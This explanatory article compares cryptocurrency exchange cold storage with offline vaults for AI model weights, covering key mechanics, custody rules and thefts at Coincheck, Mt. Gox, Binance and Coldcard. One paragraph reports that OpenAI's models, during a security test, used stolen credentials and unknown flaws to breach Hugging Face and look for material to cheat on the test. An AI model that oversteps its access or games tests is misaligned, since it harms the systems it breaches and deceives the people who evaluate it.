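# Cryptocurrency cold storage as a precedent for keeping AI model weights in offline vaults

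## What private keys and model weights are, and why both are locked away

Cold storage means keeping the secret keys to cryptocurrency on devices with no network connection. Cryptocurrency exchanges, the companies through which many people buy and sell coins such as Bitcoin, have used it for more than a decade to protect most of what they hold for customers, usually with a rule that several people must approve each withdrawal. AI developers seem to have a similar storage problem. An expensive training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. One proposal is to put copies that nobody is currently using into an offline vault. Exchanges have long defended roughly similar vaults against thieves with a great deal to gain, and some exchanges have publicly lost enormous sums.

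### How a blockchain transfer works

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers hold in identical copies and update by the same rules. It lists amounts against addresses, which are short strings of characters, and contains no names. Anyone can send coins to an address, but sending coins from it takes a secret number called a private key. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known networks, a private key is 32 bytes long, or 64 letters and digits when written out, which fit on a slip of paper. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so nobody will guess one that its owner picked at random.

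Some early users instead derived their keys from passwords they could remember. *SoK* (Homoliak and Perešíni, 2024), a security review of wallets (the programs and devices that manage keys), cites research showing that thieves stole the coins protected by most of the weak keys in Bitcoin within a day of the keys' creation, and more likely within minutes. The ledger's rules don't distinguish a thief from the owner, so anyone who has the key can spend the coins.

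A wallet calculates the address from the private key in steps that are easy to carry out but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. *SoK* (Erinle, Kethepalli and colleagues, 2023), a survey of wallet designs and thefts, describes the usual order. The wallet draws a random private key, computes a public key from it, and hashes the public key to get the address (a hash is a short fingerprint of some data, from which nobody can work back to the data). Bitcoin and Ethereum both use an elliptic curve called secp256k1 to compute the public key. If *k* is the private key and *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on the curve, the public key is *K* = *kG*, meaning *G* added to itself *k* times by the curve's own rule of addition. A laptop can compute *K* from *k* in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover *k* from *K* in any useful time.

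To make a payment, the wallet writes a message with the amount and the recipient, hashes it to a number *h*, and signs *h*. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that both networks started with, the wallet picks a fresh random number *u*, computes the point *uG*, and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as *r*. It then computes *s* = (*h* + *rk*)/*u*, with all the arithmetic done modulo a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone with the public key *K* can then compute (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*K*. Substituting *kG* for *K* reduces this expression to *uG*, so its horizontal coordinate is *r*, which proves that the signer knew the private key *k*. The private key never leaves the wallet. Because *h* depends on the message, nobody can reuse the signature from one payment to authorize a larger one.

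None of this arithmetic needs a network. Homoliak and Perešíni describe how hardware wallets take in an unsigned message, show it to the owner and return a signature, all while the key stays in sealed storage. Only the signed message has to go over the network. Offline custody of coins works because the owner can use the key without ever putting it on a connected machine.

Once the message is broadcast, the computers on the network check the signature and add the payment to the ledger. After that, no authority can reverse it. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer can often reverse it or freeze the receiving account, because banks control the records. On a blockchain, coins can leave the thief's address only with a signature from the thief's key. A court can order a person to hand coins over, and police can seize the device that holds a key, but neither can edit the ledger. The nearest thing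 to an exception is a change in the network's rules, which victims cannot count on. In 2016 most of the Ethereum community agreed to a change that returned the proceeds of a large theft, and the minority who refused carried on with the old ledger as a separate currency.

An exchange concentrates this risk, because it holds the keys to the coins its customers deposit for trading. Homoliak and Perešíni compare the arrangement to a bank, with trust centralised in the provider, and point to a long run of break-ins at such services. Many exchanges also pool deposits in what Erinle and colleagues call an omnibus setup, where the company keeps all its users' funds under a few shared addresses and tracks in its own books who owns what. A handful of 32-byte numbers may then control the savings of a great many people, and a thief who gets them can take the money within minutes, without having to find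 a buyer. The survey examined 84 notable wallet incidents between 2012 and 2024, with losses of 5.4 billion dollars, or about 64 million per incident. Because the sample covers only notable cases and includes other kinds of wallets, it gives a rough idea of how much thieves can take but is little help in estimating how often a typical exchange loses money.

Exchanges responded by dividing their holdings between hot wallets, whose keys are stored on a machine connected to a network, and cold wallets, whose keys are stored and used to sign transactions only on devices with no network connection.

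### Model weights and checkpoints

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing weights. It considers weights the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because the data, computing power and improvements in method that make a model expensive all end up in them. It cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

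A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training, so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault, and save more after each later stage of work. Some checkpoints also include the data needed to resume training, such as the two running averages that common training methods keep for every weight. This data can make a checkpoint several times the size of the weights alone. Over the years a laboratory accumulates many of these files, including retired models, abandoned experiments and versions saved before developers trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

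*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the weights after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, as a thief's likely first target, but says the weights from every stage deserve protection. It also notes that many people have access to the weights because building a large model takes many teams. Earlier checkpoints arguably appeal to thieves too, because they haven't been trained to refuse requests and so have no refusals to remove.

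Weights take up far more storage than keys. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about 60 billion times the size of a private key. At a steady gigabit per second, transferring two terabytes takes around four and a half hours. RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for defenders, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block. That advantage may be shrinking. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress the weights before sneaking them out of a data centre.

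According to RAND, a thief who has the file needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and an expert might infer it from the structure of the file anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or about 11 trillion words, so the thief gets nearly all of the model's benefit while avoiding nearly all of the expense.

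The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults for every user at once, but it can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's machines. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors could remove the safeguards from stolen weights and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain legitimate developers. Their discussion of deliberately published weights also applies to stolen ones. Hosting sites can take a file down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already made. As with an irreversible cryptocurrency transfer, the defender's chance to act comes before the loss, and very little can repair it afterwards.

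The case for offline storage depends on which copies of the weights need a connection. Customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour, and RAND treats this demand as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate the weights. A checkpoint that nobody is training or serving doesn't have to be available in this way. Keeping it on a connected machine exposes it to anyone in the world who can break into the network, without any benefit. If it is stored offline, a thief has to get at the building, the staff or the procedure for taking it out again. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, which is another reason to keep idle copies elsewhere. Offline storage doesn't protect the model in daily use, probably the one most thieves want, unless it also reduces the number of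 other places from which someone could steal it.

### The public record of theft

The record of stolen coins is long, but the record for model weights is very short, and its two best-known summaries seem to disagree. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues, writing two years later, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The summaries differ mostly because RAND counted leaks, while Bengio and colleagues looked for thefts. Neither leak began with a break-in at the developer. The files got out through people who had them with permission or who worked with someone who did. Meta had been giving its weights to outside researchers on request, and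 Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

Several incidents in 2026 were related to weight theft, but none added a confirmed case. In April, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners because it considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, which let them use the model through someone else's account. The article does not mention anyone taking the weights, and Anthropic, which was still investigating, had found no sign that the access reached its own systems.

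A more serious intrusion occurred in July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, a malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers, and the attacker then collected credentials and reached internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models but had not yet established whether the attacker had taken customer or partner data. OpenAI said its own models had carried out the breach during a security test, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to find material that would help them cheat on the test. Although weights do not seem to have been the target, the incident shows that a vault has to guard against AI models as well as people.

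A developer can also take much of a model's value without accessing the file. In distillation, the developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens out of American models this way since at least late 2024. Offline storage doesn't prevent this, because the questions go to the model in service.

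The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. When someone steals coins, the balance at the owner's address drops publicly. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a developer that does notice may have reasons to keep quiet. With no confirmed thefts, designers of checkpoint vaults have hardly any failures of their own to learn from. Cryptocurrency exchanges have had many, and investigators have traced some of them in detail. Little published work compares checkpoint vaults with cryptocurrency cold storage at length, so the comparison has to start from how exchanges ran their vaults and how thieves got past them.

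## Hot, warm and cold storage: how an exchange divides its holdings

A cold wallet keeps a key offline. The coins themselves stay on the ledger, though newspapers often describe the wallet as something like a USB drive with coins on it. Strictly speaking, a wallet is cold only if its owner generated the key offline, stores it offline and signs with it offline. A thief who copied the key during a brief lapse in 2020 could still spend the coins in 2026, and nothing on the ledger would reveal the copy until then.

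A model checkpoint can't quite meet this standard. Developers train large models on thousands of networked machines, so the weights have usually been on a network before they go offline. A checkpoint becomes cold only if, after training, the developer moves it offline and removes the copies left on the cluster.

### Borderline cases

A hardware wallet plugged into a laptop by USB isn't strictly cold, though many people would call it that. The device generated the key internally and never exports it, but malware on the laptop can send the device a payment the owner never intended, or messages that exploit bugs in its software. This is far less dangerous than keeping the key on the laptop, but the owner is still using the key on a device with a path to the internet. The wallet is strictly cold only after the owner unplugs it, and only if the key stayed inside.

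A key printed on paper and locked in a safe is cold until somebody scans it into a server to make a payment. After that it stays hot, even if the owner deletes it from the server, because the owner can't prove that nobody copied it first or that no backup contains it. The only remedy is to generate a new key offline and send the coins to its address.

Multisig contracts are harder to classify. An ordinary Ethereum address has a single key, so owners who want several people to approve each payment often put the coins in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that releases them once enough people have signed. If every signer uses a hardware wallet, the company can truthfully say that its keys are offline. But the signers may rely on a website to prepare the transaction and show them what it does, and anyone can study the contract for bugs because it is on a public network. The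 exchange Bybit was using this kind of contract when it lost about 1.5 billion dollars in 2025. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses exchanges there, has since ruled out such contracts for cold storage, and CoinGeek quotes its instruction that cold wallets "should not include smart contracts on public blockchains". It seems reasonable to describe the keys to such a contract as cold, but not the wallet as a whole.

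### The custody cycle

The cycle starts with a device that has never been online. Staff take it into a secure room and use it to generate a long random number called a seed, from which it can calculate as many private keys as needed. They copy the seed onto paper or metal and store the copies in separate places, since losing every copy would mean losing the coins. *The Problem With Cryptocurrency Custody* (Hackett, 2019) mentions safety deposit boxes and vaults inside granite mountains. Larger custodians often use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer built to hold keys and sign with them. In its guidance to banks, Hong Kong's monetary authority (HKMA, 2024) calls for such devices, offline generation where practicable, and a limit on how long each key stays in use.

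The exchange then needs addresses where customers can deposit coins, and it can produce them on a connected server without exposing any private key. In a common Bitcoin scheme, staff bring a public key *K* = *kG* and an extra number called the chain code out of the secure room. For customer number *i*, the server hashes *K*, the chain code and *i* to get a number *t*, and computes a new public key, *K* + *tG*. The offline device can calculate the matching private key as *k* + *t*, because (*k* + *t*)*G* = *K* + *tG*. The server can create millions of deposit addresses this way but can't spend from them. One weakness is that anyone who has *K*, the chain code and the private key for one customer's address can subtract *t* to recover *k*, then calculate the private keys for all the other customers' addresses.

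Some exchanges take deposits directly at cold addresses. Others receive them at connected addresses and sweep them into cold storage at intervals. Neither method requires opening the vault, because receiving coins doesn't need a key. The exchange must check the destination of each sweep, because malware could divert the deposits by substituting a thief's address.

Customers expect withdrawals within minutes, so the exchange keeps a hot balance large enough to last until staff next open the vault. Suppose withdrawals on different days are independent and follow a bell curve, with an average of 4 units a day and a standard deviation of 4. Over two days, customers withdraw 8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7. If staff open the vault every second day, a hot balance of 20 units will be enough in about 98% of two-day periods. If they open it only once a week, they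 need about 50 units for the same level of cover. A more laborious cold storage process can therefore leave more coins exposed in the hot wallet if it leads staff to open the vault less often.

Real withdrawals are less regular than this, because frightened customers tend to withdraw at the same time. The exchange then has to keep them waiting or open the vault in a hurry. Swambo's doctoral thesis, *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2022), treats the trade-off between security and accessibility as inherent to custody. Hackett adds that owners of coins in cold storage can miss out on the rewards that some networks pay to holders who help run the network.

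Many exchanges place a warm wallet between the hot and cold ones. Its keys are on a connected machine, so it can refill the hot wallet quickly, but its transfers need stricter approval than the hot wallet's. With a warm wallet, an exchange needs to visit the vault less often. Any estimate of what a remote attacker could take still has to include the warm balance along with the hot one.

To move coins out of cold storage, staff use a connected computer to prepare an unsigned transaction that specifies the amount, destination and fee. They carry it to the offline device on a memory card, or display it as a QR code for the device's camera. The device shows the details and signs once the approvers confirm them. Staff transfer the signed transaction back the same way, and a connected computer broadcasts it to the network. Malware on that computer can delay the payment but can't redirect it without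 invalidating the signature.

Malware on the computer that prepares the transaction is more dangerous. The signing device is air-gapped, meaning it has no network link, but staff carry data to it every time they sign. The malware can put a false destination in that data, and if the approvers don't notice, the device will produce a valid signature for the thief's payment.

### What a thief can take from the hot wallet

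If an exchange holds 1,000 units and keeps 2% of them in its hot wallet, a thief who takes complete control of that wallet gets 20 units. If the exchange can replace those 20 units from its own funds, its customers lose nothing. This limit on the loss is the main benefit of dividing the holdings, and it depends on coins being divisible. A thief who steals a hot copy of a model's weights gets the whole model, however many other copies are in the vault.

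In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the biggest exchange, on 29 October 2026, most of it within 20 minutes. According to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026), the money came from an internet-connected wallet, and Binance's annual report for 2025 put its total assets in custody at about 162.8 billion dollars. On those figures the thieves took just under 4%, although the total may have changed by the day of the theft. Binance said it would cover the loss from company funds. Some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of the dollar, which their issuers can freeze, a remedy that victims of blockchain theft usually lack. Tether froze nearly 1.57 billion dollars' worth and Circle more than 800 million.

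The hackers don't seem to have stolen a key. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, from which the intruders reached a system that could submit withdrawals for signing. Binance has since found other points of entry, and its investigation isn't finished. If this account holds up, better protection for the keys would have made little difference, because the hackers could get transactions signed without stealing them.

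The arithmetic assumes that the thief cannot reach the other 980 units. For that to hold, no account or program on the connected side can have the power to order a transfer out of the cold wallet. The exchange must also stop refilling the hot wallet once a theft begins, or the thief can drain the reserve through it without attacking the vault. *The $3 Billion Kill-Switch*, from the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust (2026), claims that Binance's software kept refilling one of the drained wallets and that the hackers emptied it three times. The newsletter is a weak source and Binance has yet to explain this detail, but the mechanism is plausible.

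The exchange must also actually hold the 980 units. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange, announced in early 2019 that its founder had died and that nobody else could open its cold wallets. Court-appointed accountants later found that the exchange's known Bitcoin cold wallets had been almost empty for months. Anyone who has a cold wallet's address can check its balance on the public ledger without using the key, but QuadrigaCX's customers had no list of the addresses.

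### Coincheck

Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange, had a hot share close to 100% when it was robbed. At around 3am on 26 January 2018, according to Euromoney's *Japan's FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud*, someone used a stolen private key to transfer out about 523 million coins of a currency called NEM, worth 58 billion yen, or about 534 million dollars. The coins belonged to some 260,000 customers and were almost all the NEM that customers had deposited.

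Accounts differ on how quickly Coincheck reacted. Euromoney reports that it suspended deposits and withdrawals by 5.25am. The company's own timeline, which is probably more reliable, puts the discovery at about 11.25am, more than eight hours after the theft began. The transfers were visible on NEM's public ledger from the start, so a program comparing the company's balance there with its books could have raised an alarm within minutes.

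Coincheck admitted that it had stored the NEM in a hot wallet without multisig, Reuters reported in Fortune's *Japan Seeks to Clean Up Cryptocurrency Markets After $530 Million Coincheck Heist* (2018), so one key was enough to move everything. Its president, Koichiro Wada, blamed technical difficulties and a shortage of staff who could deal with them. That explanation is believable for a company with 71 employees that had become one of the country's biggest exchanges, but it doesn't excuse accepting the deposits. If Coincheck had kept 95% of its NEM offline, a thief with the same key could have taken about 26 million coins, worth roughly 2.9 billion yen.

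NEM's developers refused to rewrite the ledger to undo the theft. Instead, they tagged the stolen coins so that exchanges could recognise them. The foundation behind the currency said it could trace every coin but could not return any. Two days after the theft, Coincheck promised to refund about 90% of the loss from its own funds but gave no date. It paid in March, in yen rather than coins.

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) had known about weaknesses at Coincheck. Japan had required exchanges to register since April 2017 but let existing ones keep operating while they applied. Coincheck applied in September and failed at its first attempt, apparently because of problems with its systems. The FSA asked for improvements and let it stay open. After the theft, the agency asked for a report, found it inadequate, and on 29 January ordered Coincheck to explain the cause, set out who was responsible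 and establish proper risk management by 13 February. FSA staff visited the company on 2 February. The agency also told all 16 registered exchanges, and 15 others awaiting registration, to assess their systems and report back.

### Rules on cold shares

Since May 2020, Japan's amended Payment Services Act has required exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline. For any customer coins they keep online, exchanges must hold an equal amount of their own coins of the same kind offline. An exchange with 1,000 units of customers' coins could therefore keep up to 50 in a hot wallet if it held 50 of its own in reserve. If a thief emptied the hot wallet, the exchange could repay customers from the reserve, and its owners would bear the loss.

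Hong Kong's limit is tighter. The SFC's *Guidelines for Virtual Asset Trading Platform Operators*, which took effect on 1 June 2023, generally require exchanges to keep 98% of client assets in cold storage, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. Any such percentage can mislead if an exchange measures it across all its coins together. An exchange could hold 98% of its total value offline and still keep every unit of a minor currency in a hot wallet, leaving that currency's holders as exposed as Coincheck's customers were.

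The percentage of assets in cold storage also doesn't measure how good that storage is. On 15 August 2025 the SFC issued a circular on that subject. Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Elaborates On Robust Custody Standards* (2025) reprints the announcement, which refers to custody failures at several overseas platforms. The SFC had also found inadequate controls at some of the exchanges it licenses.

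The law firm Charltons describes the new requirements in *New SFC Custody Requirements for VATPs* (2025). Exchanges must generate and safeguard keys on air-gapped devices. They must let coins leave the cold wallet only for addresses on an allowlist, and they must control who can change that list. People who approve transactions must do so on dedicated devices, physically separate from their ordinary workstations. Air-gapped machines in the vault must check the important details of each transaction, and altering the code on those machines should require being physically present.

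Outside the vault, exchanges must also continuously compare the coins on the ledger with their own books, and any unexplained difference must trigger an automatic alert to a 24-hour monitoring team. The circular's examples of good practice include comparing each signed transaction with its unsigned original before broadcasting it, and blocking the transaction if they don't match. This check would catch tampering that happened after the original was created, but not an original that was already false.

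These rules cover most of Coincheck's mistakes, though exchanges may not always follow them. They treat custody as a procedure with many steps rather than a place to put keys. They apply only to exchanges licensed in Hong Kong, but the SFC intends to use them as the baseline for a separate custodian licence.

### Offline keys that thieves could guess

In the summer of 2026, thieves robbed people who had apparently followed the advice on cold storage. The victims used Coldcard, a hardware wallet from the Canadian company Coinkite that many owners never connect to a computer. *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that on 30 July an attacker emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking coins worth about $70 million. More thefts followed, and by 10 August *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) put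 the total at $100 million or more.

The fault lay in how the devices generated seeds. Coldcard was supposed to use a hardware random number generator. After a code change in March 2021, one part of the software checked whether a setting for that generator existed but not whether it was on, so the devices began to use a simple software generator instead. This generator started from the chip's serial number and internal timers and gathered no fresh randomness afterwards. The seeds looked random to their owners, but someone who could estimate the starting values could repeat the calculation, derive each candidate seed's addresses, and check the public ledger for any that held coins.

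A 12-word recovery phrase, the usual written form of a seed, should contain 128 bits of randomness, or about 3.4 × 10^38 equally likely possibilities. Coinkite estimates that its older Mk3 model provided only about 40 bits, or roughly a trillion possibilities, and that later models provided about 72. At an illustrative speed of a million guesses a second, trying all 2^40 possibilities would take less than two weeks, while trying all 2^72 would take about 150 million years. Engineers at the payments company Block, who analysed the flaw, caution that the later models may be weaker than the 72-bit estimate, because the difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the device.

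The evidence for this explanation is strong but incomplete. No public report has reconstructed a victim's seed and matched it to an emptied address, and a theft looks the same on the ledger as an owner moving coins. Coinkite accepts the explanation, and its *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* states that nobody hacked the devices and that attackers regenerated the private keys offline. The company had run AI-assisted reviews of its code in the weeks before the theft without finding the error, and several leading models missed it again afterwards. Advisor Perspectives points out that the code had also been open to public inspection.

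The keys could have met every condition of strict cold storage, since their owners generated, stored and used them on devices with no network connection. But an air gap doesn't protect a secret that thieves can work out without access to the device. Most of the victims seem to have been individuals, but an exchange also depends on the random numbers its devices generate, and its cold wallets hold far more.

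Coinkite released corrected firmware on 31 July, but installing it doesn't repair an old seed. Owners have to generate a new seed and move their coins to it before someone steals them. Those who had mixed at least 50 private rolls of a fair die into the original seed were safe from this bug, because 50 rolls supply about 129 bits of randomness on their own. Multisig protected only owners who did not rely entirely on affected Coldcards for the required signatures.

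## Refilling the hot wallet: how Mt. Gox lost its reserve

An exchange that doesn't notice a theft from its hot wallet can keep refilling the wallet from cold storage until the cold storage is empty. This may have happened at Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was the largest in the world when thieves got into it in 2011. In February 2014 it sought bankruptcy protection and announced that 850,000 bitcoins had disappeared. *Mt. Gox and the Surprising Redemption of Bitcoin's Biggest Villain* (Wieczner, 2018) puts their value at the time at about $473 million and their share of all existing bitcoins at 7%.

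Much of what the public knows about the theft comes from Kim Nilsson, a software engineer who had 12.7 bitcoins stuck at Mt. Gox. He investigated it in his spare time for more than three years, at first with other customers, under the name WizSec. His evidence that a thief drained the hot wallet is strong, but the evidence about how the cold reserve disappeared is much weaker.

### The copied wallet file

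In a 2017 talk, Nilsson listed Mt. Gox's losses, which began soon after Jed McCaleb founded the exchange in 2010. In March 2011, while McCaleb was handing the business over to its new owner, Mark Karpelès, thieves copied the hot wallet's key file and took 80,000 bitcoins. In May, someone took another 300,000 from an unsecured network drive, then got scared and returned them for a 1% fee.

The main theft began in September 2011, when, according to WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017), an intruder copied wallet.dat, the file where Bitcoin software then kept its private keys. The software could not yet protect the file with a password, so anyone with a copy could spend the coins. The thief started taking bitcoins on 1 October, mostly a few hundred at a time, and had about 630,000 by mid-2013.

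The file contained up to 100,000 keys, a small fraction of the roughly 4 million Mt. Gox eventually had. But customers kept sending deposits to addresses they had used before, and the thief could take whatever arrived there. Michael Gronager, whose company Chainalysis investigated for the bankruptcy trustee, told Wieczner that nine times out of ten the coins were gone as soon as they came in.

The thefts also confused Mt. Gox's accounts because of how Bitcoin handles change. A wallet spends whole amounts that it received earlier, like banknotes, and sends any excess back to itself, normally at a new address. The old software kept a queue of 100 unused keys for such purposes, and anyone who copied the wallet file also copied the queue. The thief's wallet and Mt. Gox's server then drew the same "new" keys from their separate copies. Nilsson found that the change from the first 100 thefts went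 to addresses that exactly matched Mt. Gox's queue as it stood at about 21:30 UTC on 11 September 2011. That match is hard to explain unless someone copied the file around then.

Mt. Gox's server had meanwhile given some of these addresses to customers for deposits. If the thief spent 300 bitcoins and 40 came back as change to a customer's address, the server credited the customer with 40 and did not record the loss of 260. This gave 48 customers a total of 44,300 bitcoins that nobody had deposited. The recipients tended to withdraw the money quickly rather than report the mistake, and Mt. Gox lost about 30,000 bitcoins this way.

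### Matching the books to the ledger

Nilsson worked mostly from outside the company. In March 2014 somebody leaked Mt. Gox's internal log of deposits and withdrawals. *The missing MtGox bitcoins* (Nilsson, 2015) describes how he searched the public ledger for transactions that matched the log's entries. Each match identified addresses that belonged to Mt. Gox. He found more by clustering, which assumes that if one transaction spends coins from two addresses, the same owner has the keys to both. With some help from insiders, his list grew to more than two million addresses.

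He then compared what Mt. Gox should have held with what it did hold. To calculate the first figure, he started from the 424,242 bitcoins that Karpelès had moved in a public transaction in 2011 to prove that the exchange had them. He then added the logged deposits and subtracted the logged withdrawals, which brought the total to about 950,000 by the time of the collapse. For the second figure, he used the balances at the addresses on his list. A small difference between the two figures appeared in August 2011 and grew to several hundred thousand bitcoins by the end of the year. By the middle of 2013, Mt. Gox had almost nothing left that it could spend.

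In this comparison, most of the logged deposits matched real transactions, which ruled out a popular theory that the missing coins had never existed. To find the thefts, Nilsson looked for payments out of Mt. Gox that had no entry in the withdrawal log.

Some of the payments missing from the leaked log were transfers into cold storage or manual repairs rather than thefts, and Nilsson had to filter these out of thousands of candidates. In 2015 he estimated about 300,000 stolen bitcoins with a strict search pattern and 800,000 with a looser one. His later estimate of 630,000 used better data. Clustering also caused errors because the thief and Mt. Gox had some of the same keys, so a program could easily mistake them for one owner.

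The ledger also doesn't show who signed a transaction. Nilsson traced the coins to wallets controlled by Alexander Vinnik, a Russian arrested in Greece in 2017. WizSec described him only as a launderer, who might have bought cheap coins from the thieves.

American prosecutors later named two other Russians. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another* (2023) summarises an indictment alleging that Alexey Bilyuchenko, Aleksandr Verner and others broke into the exchange's server in about September 2011 and took at least 647,000 bitcoins. The charge in that indictment is conspiracy to launder money. The total is within 3% of WizSec's, which gives it some support, but the two figures may not be independent because Nilsson had been passing his findings to law enforcement for years. The indictment also alleges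 that the thefts continued until at least May 2014, after Mt. Gox had closed, whereas according to WizSec they had almost stopped by mid-2013.

### The paper wallets

Nobody has shown that the thief had the keys to Mt. Gox's cold storage, which consisted of paper wallets. These were sheets printed with private keys, which the company generated in advance and locked away. As Nilsson understands it, the hot wallet automatically sent its surplus coins to these wallets, filling them one after another. When the hot wallet ran low, staff fetched a sheet and scanned its key to move the coins back. Nobody continuously monitored how much the paper wallets held or compared what went in with what came out.

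Nilsson suggests three possible explanations. Staff may have kept refilling the leaking hot wallet from cold storage, assuming that busy periods for withdrawals would even out. Someone who could enter the premises may have gained access to the paper wallets. Or a flaw in how Mt. Gox generated its keys may have let a thief work them out, as happened to Coldcard owners in 2026. Nilsson says he doesn't know enough about how the company handled its cold storage to be sure what happened.

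The refill explanation predates Nilsson's investigation. In Motherboard's *How Mt. Gox Imploded*, a company insider said in 2014 that Karpelès had unwittingly refilled the hot wallet until the offline wallets were empty. A leaked crisis plan, which Electronic Payments International reported on, also attributed the loss of the cold storage to a leak in the hot wallet, although CoinDesk (2014) quoted Karpelès as saying that Mt. Gox hadn't produced the document. Both accounts blamed the leak on transaction malleability, in which someone alters a payment's identifier so that the payment appears to have failed and the exchange sends it again. Nilsson's evidence points to copied keys instead. The two accounts could still be right about the refills, but they are weak evidence because they seem to be wrong about how the theft happened.

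Karpelès gave a different account in *Mark Karpelès on the Collapse of Mt. Gox* (McCormack, 2019), saying that the cold wallets had worked properly and that the thief took coins from the deposit system. He told Wieczner that the balances hadn't exactly fallen but had failed to rise as much as they should have. Gronager's estimate supports part of this. But a deposit stolen on arrival can't be used to pay another customer's withdrawal, so the hot wallet runs low sooner and staff have to open the vault more often. And Mt. Gox's total holdings did fall, from at least 424,242 bitcoins in 2011 to almost none two years later, apart from about 200,000 that it had mislaid.

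Some of those coins were probably in the hot wallet when the thief copied the file, and would have been stolen even without a refill. It is also unclear how much cold storage existed. Barr, a former employee, told Bitcoin Magazine that Karpelès had spoken of many cold wallets but that Barr had seen only one hot wallet. Refilling is a plausible explanation for the lost reserve, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

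### A slow leak in numbers

Suppose an exchange has 500 units in cold storage and 20 in its hot wallet. Each week customers withdraw 5 units more than they deposit, and a thief takes 10. That leaves 5 units in the hot wallet, so staff move 15 out of the vault to restore it to 20. At that rate the reserve lasts about 33 weeks (500/15), instead of the 100 weeks it would last with customer withdrawals alone. Over those 33 weeks, the thief takes about 333 units and customers take 167. If the thief had emptied the hot wallet on the first day, they would have taken only 20 units and somebody would have noticed. Keeping the hot wallet small limits how much a thief can take between refills, but the total stolen over many refills can be many times the wallet's balance.

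For every refill in this example, authorised staff use the right keys and send the coins to the right address, and the hot wallet needs them. Asking more people to approve the transfer won't help if they check only that the hot wallet is low. They might notice that refills are three times as large as they should be only if they know the customers' true net withdrawals.

The theft is even harder to see at a growing exchange. If each week customers deposit 12 units more than they withdraw and the thief takes 10, the exchange's holdings still rise by 2, so someone who checks only whether the balance is rising will miss the theft.

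The remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing what the exchange actually holds with what its records say it should hold. The calculation is short:

*G* = (*H*₀ + *D* − *W* − *F*) − *H*₁

*H*₀ is everything the exchange held at the start of the week, hot and cold together. *D* is the week's deposits, *W* its withdrawals and *F* the fees the exchange paid to the network. *H*₁ is the ledger balance at the exchange's addresses at the end of the week, and *G* is the gap. Refills don't appear because they only move coins between the exchange's own wallets, and trades between customers cancel out.

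In the first example, *H*₀ is 520. If customers deposit 45 units in the first week and withdraw 50, and fees are negligible, the exchange should have 515. The ledger shows 5 in the hot wallet and 500 in cold storage, so *G* is 10, the amount the thief took. The check gives the same result after the refill, when the hot wallet holds 20 units and cold storage holds 485. Mistaken deposits like those at Mt. Gox would widen the gap. If the server credits a customer with 2 units of the thief's change, *D* rises to 47 and *G* to 12, because the exchange owes the customer money it never received.

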